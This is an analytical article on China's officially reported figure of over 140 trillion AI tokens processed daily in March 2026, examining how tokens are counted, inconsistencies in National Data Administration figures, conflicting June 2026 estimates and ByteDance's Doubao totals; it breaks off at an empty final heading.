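# China's Reported 140 Trillion AI Tokens a Day

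## The March 2026 announcement and what a token is

In March 2026 Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, announced that artificial intelligence (AI) models in China were processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day. A token is the unit of text or other data that a language model reads or writes, often a word, part of a word or a Chinese character. Companies that run models count tokens because they usually charge by the token, and Chinese officials treat the national total as a gauge of how fast the AI industry is growing. The total directly measures activity. It rises when more people use AI, when the same people use it more, or when a model processes more text to do the same job.

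### What Liu announced

Liu gave the figure on 23 March at the China Development Forum, a meeting of senior officials and business executives in Beijing. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based international organisation, he put daily token volume (the average number of tokens models process in a day) at 100 billion at the start of 2024, 100 trillion by the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. He repeated the three figures the next day at a State Council press conference about a coming technology summit, according to Xinhua's *9th Digital China Summit to spotlight achievements, tech advancements, ecosystem development* (2026). He added that volume had grown more than 1,000 times since early 2024 and over 40 percent in three months. By his figures, the increase since early 2024 was about 1,400 times. All three figures are round, and two later accounts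 of daily volume in June 2026 conflict, one giving over 175 trillion and the other over 500 trillion.

At the press conference, Liu spoke more about what he thought the growth showed than about what had caused it. Chen (2026), in *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿*, a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes him as saying that Chinese AI had entered a stage of rapid growth and that the industry had become markedly more competitive. He also said that its uses were moving from conversational systems to agents that make decisions and act on them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, calling a model and other software repeatedly. In a second report on the forum, the World Internet Conference (2026) says Liu described agents as an important force behind the expansion of large-model applications.

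The point about agents is the most plausible part of the explanation, since a system that calls a model fifty times for one job will use far more tokens than a person who asks one question. It also has some support from industry. An Xiaopeng, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, told a data-industry expo in Guiyang later in the year that agents' token use had first overtaken people's manual use in February 2026, according to China City News (2026). Alibaba Cloud sells access to models, so An is well placed to observe this use but also has an interest in promoting it.

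Liu's other explanation was that the growth marked a large increase in the supply of datasets, of which China had built more than 100,000 "high-quality" ones by the end of 2025. The link is weak because developers use datasets mainly to train models, whereas daily token volume measures the use of models already trained. Better datasets may produce better models that people then use more, but a token count cannot show that this happened.

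Liu also made a commercial argument at the forum, calling tokens the "value anchor" of the intelligent era and a "settlement unit" between suppliers of technology and their customers. He said that some AI firms had recently earned more in 20 days than in the whole of 2025, though a firm with very little revenue in 2025 could do that and still be small. *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (Zhu, 2026) also reports him saying that tokens can be measured, priced and traded. *我国日均词元调用量突破140万亿* (Wang, 2026) had already used this wording in the official newspaper People's Daily on 23 March, adding that a new "value system" was forming around the use, distribution and settlement of tokens. Cloud companies measure and price tokens every day. Trading them is a larger claim, and the government's plans for it came later.

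The National Data Administration (NDA), which published the figure, was founded in 2023. Liu was already its head when he spoke at the China Development Forum in March 2024, according to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of the session, *数字化赋能产业转型专题研讨会* (2024). The World Economic Forum's agency profile, *National Data Administration*, says the NDA coordinates data infrastructure and the sharing and use of data, regulates the digital economy and carries out the national big data strategy. These duties help explain why Liu tied the token figure to datasets. They also mean that the agency reporting the growth has the job of promoting it. That is a reason to look for outside evidence, but not by itself a reason to think the number is false.

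### How ciyuan became the Chinese word

English uses "token" for several unrelated things, and Chinese had a different translation for each. Liu Zongzhi (2026) gives the older translations in *“词元”成为Token的中文翻译*, a newspaper article on the new term. A blockchain token is a *daibi* (代币), or substitute coin, and a computer security token is a *lingpai* (令牌), a pass that authorises its holder to do something. Neither word describes a piece of text. Academics had tried other names, including *daoyuan* (道元), which Zhang and Zhang (2025) connected with the philosophy of Laozi in *老子哲学与"道元"*.

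At the forum on 23 March, Liu Liehong used *ciyuan* (词元) to mean "token". Huanqiu's *“词元”引爆资本热潮 券商掘金AI“新大宗商品”投资主线* (2026) describes this as his first use of the word in that sense. *Ci* means word. *Yuan* means origin or basic element, and Liu Zongzhi traces it to the opening of the ancient *Book of Changes*. The same character is also the everyday way to write the yuan, China's currency. Two days later, on 25 March, the national committee for scientific and technical terms put *ciyuan* into trial use, in a notice cited in Li and Wu's *智能时代的词元经济范式* (2026). Xinhua/China Daily's *Opinions sought for data terms standards* (2026) reported that in early April a standards committee asked for public comment on 22 draft national standards for data vocabulary, which define "token" among other terms.

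Officials call the total *rijun ciyuan diaoyongliang* (日均词元调用量), often translated as "average daily token calls". The translation can mislead, because the figure counts tokens, not calls. A call is one request to a model and can involve thousands of tokens. Chinese sources sometimes blur the distinction too. China City News, for example, gives one company's daily token volume as 40 to 50 billion "times".

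### How text, images and video become tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary, and replaces each piece with its number on that list. The model processes these numbers and produces new ones, which the tokenizer turns back into text.

Developers commonly build the list by starting with single characters, or with the bytes that computers use to store them, and taking a large sample of text. They find the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in the sample, add the joined pair to the list as a new piece, and repeat until the list reaches the size they want, typically tens of thousands of entries or more. Common words end up as one token each, while rare words stay split into several.

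Take a question that Xinhua's *小词元如何撬动AI大产业* (2026) gives as a typical thing to ask an AI assistant, "What is the weather in Beijing today?" A tokenizer might split the Chinese and English versions as follows:

- 今天 / 北京 / 的 / 天气 / 如何 / ？ (today / Beijing / possessive particle / weather / how / question mark): 6 tokens
- What / is / the / weather / in / Beijing / today / ? : 8 tokens

These splits are illustrations, and another model could divide the same sentences differently. A tokenizer trained mostly on English might have few Chinese words in its list, and it would then split the Chinese sentence into nine characters and a question mark, or 10 tokens. A character missing from the list can take two or three tokens, because the tokenizer splits it into bytes. If the list lacked "Beijing", the tokenizer might split the word into "Bei" and "jing", bringing the English sentence to nine tokens.

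This is why rules of thumb for converting tokens into words disagree. People's Daily (2026), in its overseas edition of 27 May, said that one Chinese character is one to two tokens and one English word is usually one token. Xinhua put a token at about 0.75 of an English word, or about 1.3 tokens per word. The Chinese split above averages less than one token per character, below the People's Daily range, because four of its six tokens are two-character words.

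It also weakens the idea of the token as a settlement unit. A token is a clear unit for billing within one company's price list, but a national total combines tokens from many models with different vocabularies, somewhat like adding distances in miles to distances in kilometres. A company can also change its count by changing its tokenizer, even if its customers do nothing differently.

A common way to turn an image into tokens is to cut it into small squares and make each square one token. With squares 28 pixels wide, an image of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels gives 40 rows of 40, or 1,600 tokens. For video, the software takes still frames at intervals and treats each one as an image. At one frame a second, a one-minute clip of the same size would come to 96,000 tokens, although developers usually shrink or merge frames to reduce the number. Some systems that generate pictures and video do not produce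 them token by token, and the provider assigns a token count by formula for billing. Video can therefore make up a large share of a total even when few people generate it. Ouyang Rihui, an economist at the Central University of Finance and Economics, told People's Daily that ordinary questions use relatively few tokens, while generating video uses so many that providers cannot keep it free or very cheap.

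### Input, output, cached and reasoning tokens

Training creates a model, and inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Much inference passes through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. Cai Chiyu, an engineer at the State Information Center, said in CCTV's *词元消耗量成AI产业发展“晴雨表” 新型商业逻辑正加速演进* (Ding, Liu and Wang, 2026) that a company used to buy a piece of software once, but can now call a model's interface and pay for the tokens it uses.

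Each request involves input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. The input is usually much longer than the user's latest question, because a model keeps no memory between requests and a chat application normally resends the earlier conversation each time. Suppose a user asks ten questions of 200 tokens each and receives ten answers of 300 tokens each. The conversation is 5,000 tokens long. But the second request also includes the first question and answer, the third includes the first two of each, and so on. Over the ten requests, the model reads 24,500 input tokens and writes 3,000 output tokens, for a total of 27,500.

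Of that input, 22,500 tokens are repeats. Providers can store the results of processing them and reuse those results at lower cost. Input tokens handled this way are called cached tokens. In this example, including them in a company's total makes the count more than five times as large. Agents add to the effect because they may resend their instructions and the record of their work so far at every step.

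Reasoning tokens are output tokens that a model writes while working out an answer, and users often don't see them. A model that writes 2,000 reasoning tokens before a 300-token answer has produced 2,300 output tokens. A newer model that reasons at greater length will raise the total even if its users ask the same questions.

### How much is 140 trillion?

A daily volume of 140 trillion tokens is about 1.6 billion per second. Dividing China's total economic output by its output per head, both from the National Bureau of Statistics' *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), gives a population of about 1.4 billion. The daily volume is then close to 100,000 tokens per person, which by Xinhua's rule would be 75,000 English words, roughly the length of a novel.

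Nobody reads or types this much in a day, but Xinhua notes that one complex agent task can use tens of thousands of tokens, so a few such tasks would account for one person's daily share. Over a 30-day month the share comes to 3 million tokens, less than a third of the 10 million in the smallest personal plan that People's Daily lists from China Telecom. The average is also calculated as if all the use were domestic. *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Liu emphasised "token exports", the sale of Chinese AI processing to customers abroad. If the total includes any of these tokens, the share for people in China would be lower.

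Zhang Xianghong, a member of the NDA's expert advisory committee, told CCTV that 140 trillion tokens equal 1,000 trillion (1000万亿) Chinese words, or the resources of 250 National Libraries of China. The word count is too high, since it implies about seven words per token. By the People's Daily rule, 140 trillion tokens make 70 to 140 trillion characters, or 35 to 70 trillion words if an average word has two characters. Zhang's figure is 14 to 29 times that. Even at one word per token, it would be seven times too high. An extra zero might explain the error, since 100 trillion words would be about 0.7 words per token, close to Xinhua's rule for English, but this is a guess.

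The library comparison depends on what Zhang meant by a library. His two numbers together imply 4 trillion words per library, or 40 million books of 100,000 words, so he may have meant the printed collection. In that case, 35 to 140 trillion words would fill between 9 and 35 libraries. If he meant the digital holdings, a full day's 140 trillion tokens would fill less than a third of one library. Zhu reports that 890 petabytes of datasets equal about 310 times the National Library's digital resources, which puts one library at roughly 2.9 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A Chinese character normally takes three bytes to store, so at one or two characters per token, the day's tokens would take up less than one petabyte.

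## The official figures from 2024 to 2026 and how they are collected

Officials have given the daily volume for only a few dates, mostly in speeches and at press conferences. Liu Liehong told a State Council press conference on 14 August 2025 that volume was 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and over 30 trillion in mid-2025 (TechNode, *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand*, 2025). In March 2026 he gave figures of 100 trillion for the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion for March.

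The NDA published two more figures on 29 April 2026, in the 2025 edition of its National Data Resource Survey Report. CCTV's *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿* (Liu and Liu, 2026) reported that daily volume grew from over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end, and that models processed about 21,100 trillion tokens that year. China Daily's *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) gave the same daily figures, along with Liu Liehong's figure of 140 trillion.

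The NDA does not appear to have announced a daily figure for any month after March. Other sources have given two conflicting figures for June 2026. Securities Times' *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) carries a report by the state broadcaster's finance channel, CCTV Finance, that volume had passed 500 trillion. IT Home (2026), a technology news site, relayed a figure of over 175 trillion from CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry.

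| Period | Tokens | Who gave the figure, and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 100 billion a day | Liu Liehong, August 2025 | TechNode |
| Start of 2025 | Over 1 trillion a day | NDA survey report, April 2026 | Liu and Liu |
| End of June 2025 | Over 30 trillion a day | Liu Liehong, August 2025 | TechNode |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion a day | Liu Liehong, March 2026 | Zhu |
| All of 2025 | About 21,100 trillion in total | NDA survey report, April 2026 | Liu and Liu |
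| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion a day | Liu Liehong, March 2026 | Zhu |
| June 2026 | Over 175 trillion a day | CCID, October 2026 | IT Home |
| June 2026 | Over 500 trillion a day | CCTV Finance, August 2026, naming no source | Securities Times |

Accounts differ on the period that the 140 trillion covers. Zhu quotes Liu on 24 March as giving the average "so far this month", while CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, gives it as the average for the first quarter. March is the better reading, because if volume had risen smoothly from 100 trillion and averaged 140 trillion over the quarter, it would have reached about 190 trillion by the end of March, more than CCID's figure for June. Mao Shengyong, deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics, also gave 140 trillion as the March figure on 16 April, after the quarter had ended, according to TechNode's *China authority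 says daily AI token usage exceeds 140 trillion in March* (2026).

### How fast the volume doubled

Volume grew 1,400 times in the 26 or 27 months from the start of 2024 to March 2026. That is about 10.5 doublings, or one about every 2.5 months on average, though the growth rate differed greatly between periods.

| Interval | Length | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 to start of 2025 | 12 months | 10 times | 3.6 months |
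| Start of 2025 to end of June 2025 | 6 months | 30 times | 1.2 months |
| End of June 2025 to end of 2025 | 6 months | 3.3 times | 3.5 months |
| End of 2025 to March 2026 | 3 months | 1.4 times | 6.2 months |

These doubling times are approximate because officials rounded the figures and often gave them as minimums. If "over 1 trillion" at the start of 2025 meant 2 trillion, for example, volume doubled every 2.8 months in 2024 and every 1.5 months in the first half of 2025. The length of the last interval is also uncertain. If the 100 trillion figure is for the final days of December and the 140 trillion figure is for the first three weeks of March, the interval is closer to two and a half months and the doubling time is about five months.

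Growth still slows after these adjustments. Liu's comparison with early 2024, "more than 1,000 times", is correct but a poor guide to the current pace, because most of that growth had happened by the middle of 2025. Since then, growth has looked more linear than exponential. Daily volume rose by about 12 trillion tokens a month in the second half of 2025 and by about 13 trillion a month in early 2026. The increase in the first three months of 2026 was still larger than the entire daily volume Liu had reported for June 2025.

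### The 2025 total does not fit the daily figures

The total for 2025 can be used to check the daily figures. At 21,100 trillion tokens, it implies an average of 58 trillion a day. This total is 2.7 times what the year would have produced if daily volume had grown at a constant percentage rate from 1 trillion to 100 trillion. The average would then have been 21.5 trillion a day (99 divided by the natural logarithm of 100), for a total of about 7,800 trillion.

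Growth was not constant, so the mid-2025 figure allows a closer test. Constant percentage growth from 1 trillion to 30 trillion tokens a day gives about 1,500 trillion tokens for the first half of the year, and from 30 trillion to 100 trillion a day gives about 10,700 trillion for the second half. The reported total is still 1.7 times the 12,200 trillion that these daily figures imply.

Volume could have risen early in each half and then levelled off, but the official figures make this unlikely. The most generous assumption is that models processed 30 trillion tokens every day from 1 January to 30 June, for a total of 5,400 trillion. The second half would then have had to average 85 trillion a day, which is possible if volume climbed quickly over the summer. But the same official series puts the start of the year at little more than 1 trillion a day. If volume instead rose in a straight line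 from 1 trillion to 30 trillion, the second half would have had to average 99 trillion. Volume would have had to more than triple around 1 July and then hardly grow for six months. With constant percentage growth in the first half, the required average is 106 trillion, which is above the year-end level. Volume would have had to go well past 100 trillion in the autumn and fall back by December, which no official has reported.

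So the figures probably do not all measure the same thing. One possible explanation is that the NDA counted more companies, or more kinds of use, when it compiled the annual total than when Liu spoke in August 2025, and did not revise the older daily figures. If the figures for the start and end of the year are kept, and volume grew at a constant percentage rate within each half, it would have to have been about 90 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025 to produce the reported total, three times what Liu reported.

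The NDA's count of datasets has a similar break, which makes this explanation more credible. Liu said in August 2025 that China had more than 35,000 high-quality datasets at the end of June. *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*, by the Science and Technology Daily journalist Liu Yuanyuan (2026), says the survey report counted more than 110,000 at the end of 2025, up 61 percent over the year, which implies about 68,000 at the end of 2024. If these figures belonged to one series, the number of datasets would have fallen by half in six months and then tripled. The survey far more likely counted datasets that the August figure left out.

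The early token figures may also have had narrow coverage. Lizzie Li, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, estimates that businesses in China used 114 trillion tokens through one kind of model service in 2024 and 1,944 trillion in 2025. If daily use grew smoothly between the official figures for 2024, the total for that year was about 140 trillion tokens. The services IDC counts would then have made up about four-fifths of all use in 2024 but only 9 percent in 2025. A boom in consumer apps could explain part of this fall. The official figures for 2024 may also have missed much of the use outside business services.

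The annual total may also disagree with the daily figures because it contains an error, or because the NDA estimated it by a method other than adding up daily volumes. iiMedia Research's *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 24,619 trillion tokens, 17 percent above the official one. This suggests that the official total has the right order of magnitude, but the iiMedia estimate fits the daily figures even less well and does not explain the disagreement.

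### The National Data Resource Survey

The annual total appears in the report of a survey that the NDA runs under China's Statistics Law. The NDA set out the survey's rules and questionnaire in *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), a document that it issued in January 2025 with the approval of the National Bureau of Statistics and that remains valid until January 2028. The law requires those surveyed to answer truthfully and on time, and forbids them to refuse. They fall into these groups:

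- provincial data departments, and police departments that report on data security
- national laboratories, key laboratories and scientific data centres
- central state-owned companies, some banks and the exchanges on which companies trade data
- "data service providers", which are software and information technology companies with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan that spend at least 10 percent of it on data technology and products
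- "data users", which are companies in other industries with annual revenue of at least 100 million yuan and their own data centre, computing centre or private cloud storage
- industry associations, which report on the products of their sectors

The annual survey covers the mainland but not Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. Respondents report on the previous calendar year by 28 February, most of them through an online platform. Provincial data departments check the answers from companies in their area and pass them to the NDA, while central state-owned companies report directly to the NDA. Whoever adds up the answers must compare them with earlier ones and ask the respondent about any large change.

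A company that develops AI models would normally count as a data service provider. On its form, it reports how many general-purpose and industry-specific large models it has, with a large model defined as one with at least 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It also reports how many times a week the models are used, how much data it uses to develop AI, how much computing capacity it has, and how many people use its AI apps each day. Neither this form nor any other has a line for tokens. The closest figure is the weekly number of uses, but converting it to tokens would require knowing the average length of a use, which varies widely.

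*全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, the National Data Administration's report on the survey that used this questionnaire, accordingly has no token figure. The survey received 14,400 valid responses, of which 14,079 came from companies: 5,911 data technology companies, 8,067 companies that use data and 101 central state-owned companies. It sampled large, medium and small companies separately and weighted the results by the number of companies in each group to estimate how much data all of China's companies produce and store. The 2025 report also draws on a sample, since Qiu (2026), in *我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*, cites the share of "sample companies" that had bought data.

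Sampling of this kind works less well for tokens than for something thousands of companies do on a broadly similar scale, such as storing business records. A few large providers process much of the token volume, so the quality of a national total depends mainly on whether those providers reported and what they chose to count, and very little on how many manufacturers were surveyed.

It is unclear where the token total in the 2025 report came from. The NDA may have added a question about tokens to the survey, as it added items on AI and large models for 2024, but no newer questionnaire appears to be public. It may instead have taken the total from outside the survey, as it did for some figures in the 2024 report. That report's footnotes attribute the national computing capacity to the website of the Digital China Summit and the growth in open government data to a laboratory at Fudan University.

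This distinction matters because the survey's own figures are much more consistent. The 2024 report put the data that China produced that year at 41.06 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). The 2025 report gives 52.26 zettabytes and growth of 27.28 percent, which is consistent with the 2024 total to the last decimal place. The figures for stored data are consistent too. Computing capacity for AI, by contrast, goes from 90 EFLOPS in the 2024 report to 1,590 in the 2025 one (an EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). Growth alone is unlikely to explain an almost 18-fold increase in a year. The two figures probably measure different things, or calculations at different levels of numerical precision. If the token total also came from outside the survey, the survey's careful sampling is not evidence that the total is accurate.

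The 2025 report also measures AI use by data volume, but this is a poor check on the token count because text takes up very little space. According to Liu Yuanyuan, training and inference used 199.48 exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), up 43 percent. Inference accounted for 101.34 exabytes, exceeding training for the first time. At three bytes per token, 21,100 trillion tokens come to about 0.06 exabytes, less than a thousandth of the inference data. The rest must be mostly images, video, sensor readings and other material, much of which may never pass through a language model. That would also explain how total data use could grow by less than half in a year when daily token volume supposedly grew a hundredfold.

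### Where the monthly figures come from

Even a survey that asked about tokens could not have produced the 140 trillion figure. Respondents to an annual survey had until 28 February 2026 to report on 2025, and Liu gave his figure for March 2026 before that month ended. Such a survey also could not have produced the June 2025 figure he gave that August. The NDA must have a faster source, but neither Liu nor the agency appears to have named it.

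The NDA may simply ask the large model companies for their totals and add them up. Those companies already count tokens for billing, so this would take days rather than months, but the national figure would then depend on each company's own definitions. Alternatively, a research institute could estimate the figure from the totals that companies announce, with an allowance for the rest. Either method would explain why the figures are so round.

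Automatic monitoring is less likely. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reported for Xinhua that at the end of 2025 the NDA had a trial platform that could monitor 857 EFLOPS of the country's computing capacity. That is about half of the 1,590 EFLOPS in the survey report, if the two figures use the same measure. Gao does not connect the platform with tokens, and a system that tracks how much capacity exists or is idle would not normally record how many tokens a model takes in and produces.

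In April, Mao Shengyong gave the same figure as Liu and the same growth of more than 40 percent. He was most likely repeating the NDA's number, not confirming it from a second agency. Under the survey rules, the NDA gives the National Bureau of Statistics annual figures on how much data China produces, stores, exchanges and uses, which would not include a token figure for March.

### What the total includes

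The official statements and press accounts explain what a token is, but none specifies which tokens count, so an outsider cannot reproduce the figure. Several choices about what to count could change the total a great deal.

Cached tokens are probably the largest unknown, since including them may make the total several times larger. No official has said whether the NDA counts them. The NDA also has not said whether it counts both input and output tokens, although companies normally charge for both.

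Companies' internal use is another gap. A large internet company may run models to sort videos, write advertisements or help its own programmers, and nobody buys those tokens. If the NDA takes its figures from company totals, it may count this work for some companies and miss it for others. It may also miss use by organisations that run a model on their own servers, because no provider sees that use.

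It is also unclear whether "China" refers to users in China, models developed by Chinese companies, or data centres in China. A foreign customer's use of a Chinese model in a Chinese data centre would count under the second and third definitions but not the first. The survey goes by location, since its respondents are organisations on the mainland, but nothing shows that the daily figures do too. Liu is interested in selling tokens abroad, which suggests that he would not exclude foreign customers, but he has not said that the figure includes them.

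The national total may also count some tokens twice. Suppose a travel company builds an assistant on a model it rents from a cloud provider. Both companies might report the assistant's tokens. To avoid this problem with stored data, the survey instructs companies that sell cloud storage to leave out what they hold for customers. The NDA has published no such instruction for tokens.

Liu Liehong considers the figure a key indicator of the AI industry's ability to create value, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). The missing definition is a serious weakness in such an indicator, because growth between two dates is meaningful only if the NDA counted the same things on both. The arithmetic for 2025 gives reason to doubt that it did.

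### Two figures for June 2026

The two figures for June 2026 conflict for the same reason, since neither comes with a definition. The larger one appeared first, on 27 August, when CCTV Finance reported that daily volume had passed 500 trillion "as of June" in an item about competition between model developers and the shortage of computing capacity. The item quotes unnamed people in the industry on other points but gives no source for the token figure. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) repeated the figure in English the next day. CCTV Finance used it again on 17 November, this time calling it the "latest data" without giving a month, and Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) relayed that report.

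Others continued to use the March figure throughout the summer. Wei Liang, deputy head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another research body under the industry ministry, cited 140 trillion on a television programme in July, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). Global Times used the figure in a headline later that month, *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026). The data-industry expo in Guiyang opened on 28 August, one day after the CCTV Finance report, and Liu Liehong spoke there about tokens. Yet China City News's 7 September report on the expo still gave 140 trillion for March as the most recent figure. If the NDA had known of a rise to 500 trillion, the expo would have been an obvious place to announce it. This is only weak evidence against the larger figure, but it suggests that the NDA was not the source.

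CCID published the smaller figure, 175 trillion, on 31 October in a report on ten trends in innovation. CCTV News covered the report the next day, so the state broadcaster has now carried both figures. IT Home's account gives no source for the 175 trillion, though there are signs that CCID used NDA material. The same passage reports that inference data had exceeded training data for the first time, as the NDA's survey found. It also gives growth since early 2024 as "more than 1,000 times", as Liu did in March, although 175 trillion would be 1,750 times the early-2024 figure.

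Both figures are minimums, so both could be true, but nobody who believed that volume had reached 500 trillion would describe it as over 175 trillion. Measured from March, 175 trillion implies that volume doubles about every 9 months, while 500 trillion implies about every 1.6 months. CCID's figure continues the recent trend almost exactly, with daily volume growing by about 12 trillion tokens each month, as it did in the second half of 2025. The CCTV Finance figure would require daily volume to grow by 120 trillion each month, about nine times the pace of early 2026.

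On that evidence, CCID's smaller figure looks safer, but it is lower than one company's reported total. Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, said that the company's Doubao model alone was processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). Since one company cannot process more tokens than the whole country, either CCID's figure is too low or it leaves out tokens that ByteDance counts, such as those from its own apps or from customers abroad.

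Tan's statement also allows a rough estimate of the national total in June 2026. He said Doubao's volume had grown more than tenfold in a year, so it was at most 18 trillion a day in mid-2025, or no more than 60 percent of the 30 trillion that Liu reported for the country. If Doubao's share was no higher a year later, the national total was at least 300 trillion a day. That assumption could easily be wrong, since ByteDance may have gained ground on its rivals.

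The growth in computing capacity, however, is easier to reconcile with a rise to 175 trillion tokens than with a rise to 500 trillion. Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, told the Guiyang expo that China's AI computing capacity had grown by 50.9 percent between the end of 2025 and the end of June 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Over the same six months, a rise from 100 trillion to 175 trillion tokens would require each unit of capacity to process only 16 percent more tokens, while a rise to 500 trillion would require it to process 3.3 times as many. Better software, smaller models, heavier use of cached tokens or a shift of capacity from training to inference could produce a gain of that size, but it would be a very large change for half a year.

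The two figures may differ because they cover different things. CCTV Finance's source may have added up company totals that include cached tokens, internal use and foreign customers, while CCID may have used a narrower official series. Nothing published confirms this. Given Doubao's total, 175 trillion is too low to include everything that Chinese companies process, and the origin of the 500 trillion figure is unknown. It is unsafe to calculate a growth rate from March to June from these figures until their sources explain how they obtained them.

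## What Chinese AI companies and market researchers count

The companies that run AI models have the original counts, so their announcements are the most direct check on the official figures. That check depends mostly on ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin. ByteDance regularly announces a daily token volume for its Doubao models, while its main rivals tend to announce growth rates. Market research firms provide some of the missing data, but each measures a different part of the market.

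### ByteDance's Doubao models

ByteDance began selling access to its Doubao models in May 2024 through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Volume was then 120 billion tokens a day and had passed 180 trillion by 23 June 2026, according to Li Yutong's *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (2026). Researchers at the Bank of China (2025) put it at 16.4 trillion in May 2025, up 310 percent since December 2024, which implies about 4 trillion that December. KrASIA's *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (2025) gives figures for March and September 2025. On 2 April 2026, Volcano Engine announced that volume had passed 120 trillion and doubled in three months, according to Cheng Yu's *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens* (2026). That implies about 60 trillion at the end of 2025.

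| Date | Doubao tokens a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion | Li Yutong |
| December 2024 | About 4 trillion (implied) | Bank of China |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion | KrASIA |
| May 2025 | 16.4 trillion | Bank of China |
| September 2025 | Over 30 trillion | KrASIA |
| End of 2025 | About 60 trillion (implied) | Cheng Yu |
| 2 April 2026 | Over 120 trillion | Cheng Yu |
| 23 June 2026 | Over 180 trillion | Li Yutong |

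Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, said in June that there was no sign of a slowdown, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Daily volume rose by about 60 trillion tokens in both the first and second quarters of 2026, so growth had not slowed in absolute terms, but the doubling time lengthened from three months to about four and a half.

CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) relayed a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost on 25 March that Volcano Engine had passed 100 trillion tokens a day. A rise from 100 trillion to 120 trillion in eight days would be far too fast for a company whose volume doubles every three months. The simplest explanation is that both figures are minimums and that the true volume on 25 March was nearer 113 trillion. LatePost also said that most of the volume came from China and that overseas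 business was growing quickly, so some of the volume may not belong in a count of use within China.

ByteDance uses most Doubao tokens itself rather than selling them to outside customers. Zhang and Liu, analysts at Guosen Securities, estimated that internal use accounted for more than 80 percent of the volume in May 2025 (Zhang and Liu (2025), in *AI Agent开发平台、模型、应用现状与发展趋势*). ByteDance uses the models in its own consumer apps, including the Doubao chatbot and the image and video generator Dreamina, and in businesses such as Douyin and the office software Lark. The chatbot probably accounts for only part of this use. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports 382 million monthly Doubao users and 180 trillion tokens a day. If those users accounted for all the tokens, each would use about 470,000 a day, or 17 conversations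 of ten questions each by the earlier example. Video, agents and automated work inside the company must make up much of the rest.

ByteDance's token counts may be accurate, but the company chooses when to publish them and has a strong incentive to use the broadest definition. Volcano Engine announces them at product launches, and Tan calls token use "a core metric for measuring the pace of AI development". Cheng Zi reports in *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market* that Volcano Engine has made token consumption a central target for its sales staff, and that sales of model access count for several times as much as ordinary cloud sales in their bonuses. ByteDance describes the figures as daily averages without specifying the period, and an average over a busy week would overstate normal volume. Use can be very uneven; for example, Yanxia Lu, a research director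 at IDC, mentions an education company that uses 200 billion tokens a day in its busiest periods, twice the official volume for the whole country in early 2024.

### What other companies publish

Alibaba is the most important gap. According to VectorShift's summary of the company's March 2026 earnings call, token use on Model Studio, Alibaba's platform for selling access to models, had grown sixfold in three months. In May its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said only that use had grown "substantially" over the quarter, according to Alibaba Cloud. Neither statement includes a total, but IDC's figures allow a rough estimate. IDC put business use of models on public clouds at 9.6 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025, and gave Alibaba Cloud 27 percent of this market in the first half of that year (Yicai Global, 2025). If its share held, Alibaba Cloud was processing about 2.6 trillion tokens a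 day in December and, after sixfold growth, about 16 trillion in March. This estimate excludes Alibaba's own apps.

Tencent said its Hunyuan 3 model had 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2, TechNode reports, but it gave no base figure, so the total can't be calculated. Xiaomi said its MiMo model passed 1 trillion tokens a day in early April 2026, according to CnTechPost.

No daily total for March 2026 appears to be public for Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax, but there is indirect evidence for some. IDC gave Baidu's cloud business 17 percent of public cloud use in the first half of 2025. That share of the end-of-year volume would be about 1.6 trillion tokens a day. Zhipu ranked among the top five providers by revenue in 2025 but not by tokens, so it probably sells fewer tokens at higher prices. According to CnTechPost's *China's daily AI token usage surges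 past 140 trillion* (2026), MiniMax planned in March 2026 to limit traffic at peak hours because demand for its M2.7 model had exceeded expectations.

Small providers each add very little to the total. Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026) describes a company in Guizhou whose daily volume rose from under 3 billion tokens in January to nearly 12 billion in April. Reaching 140 trillion would take more than 11,000 companies with that April volume.

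### Adding up March 2026

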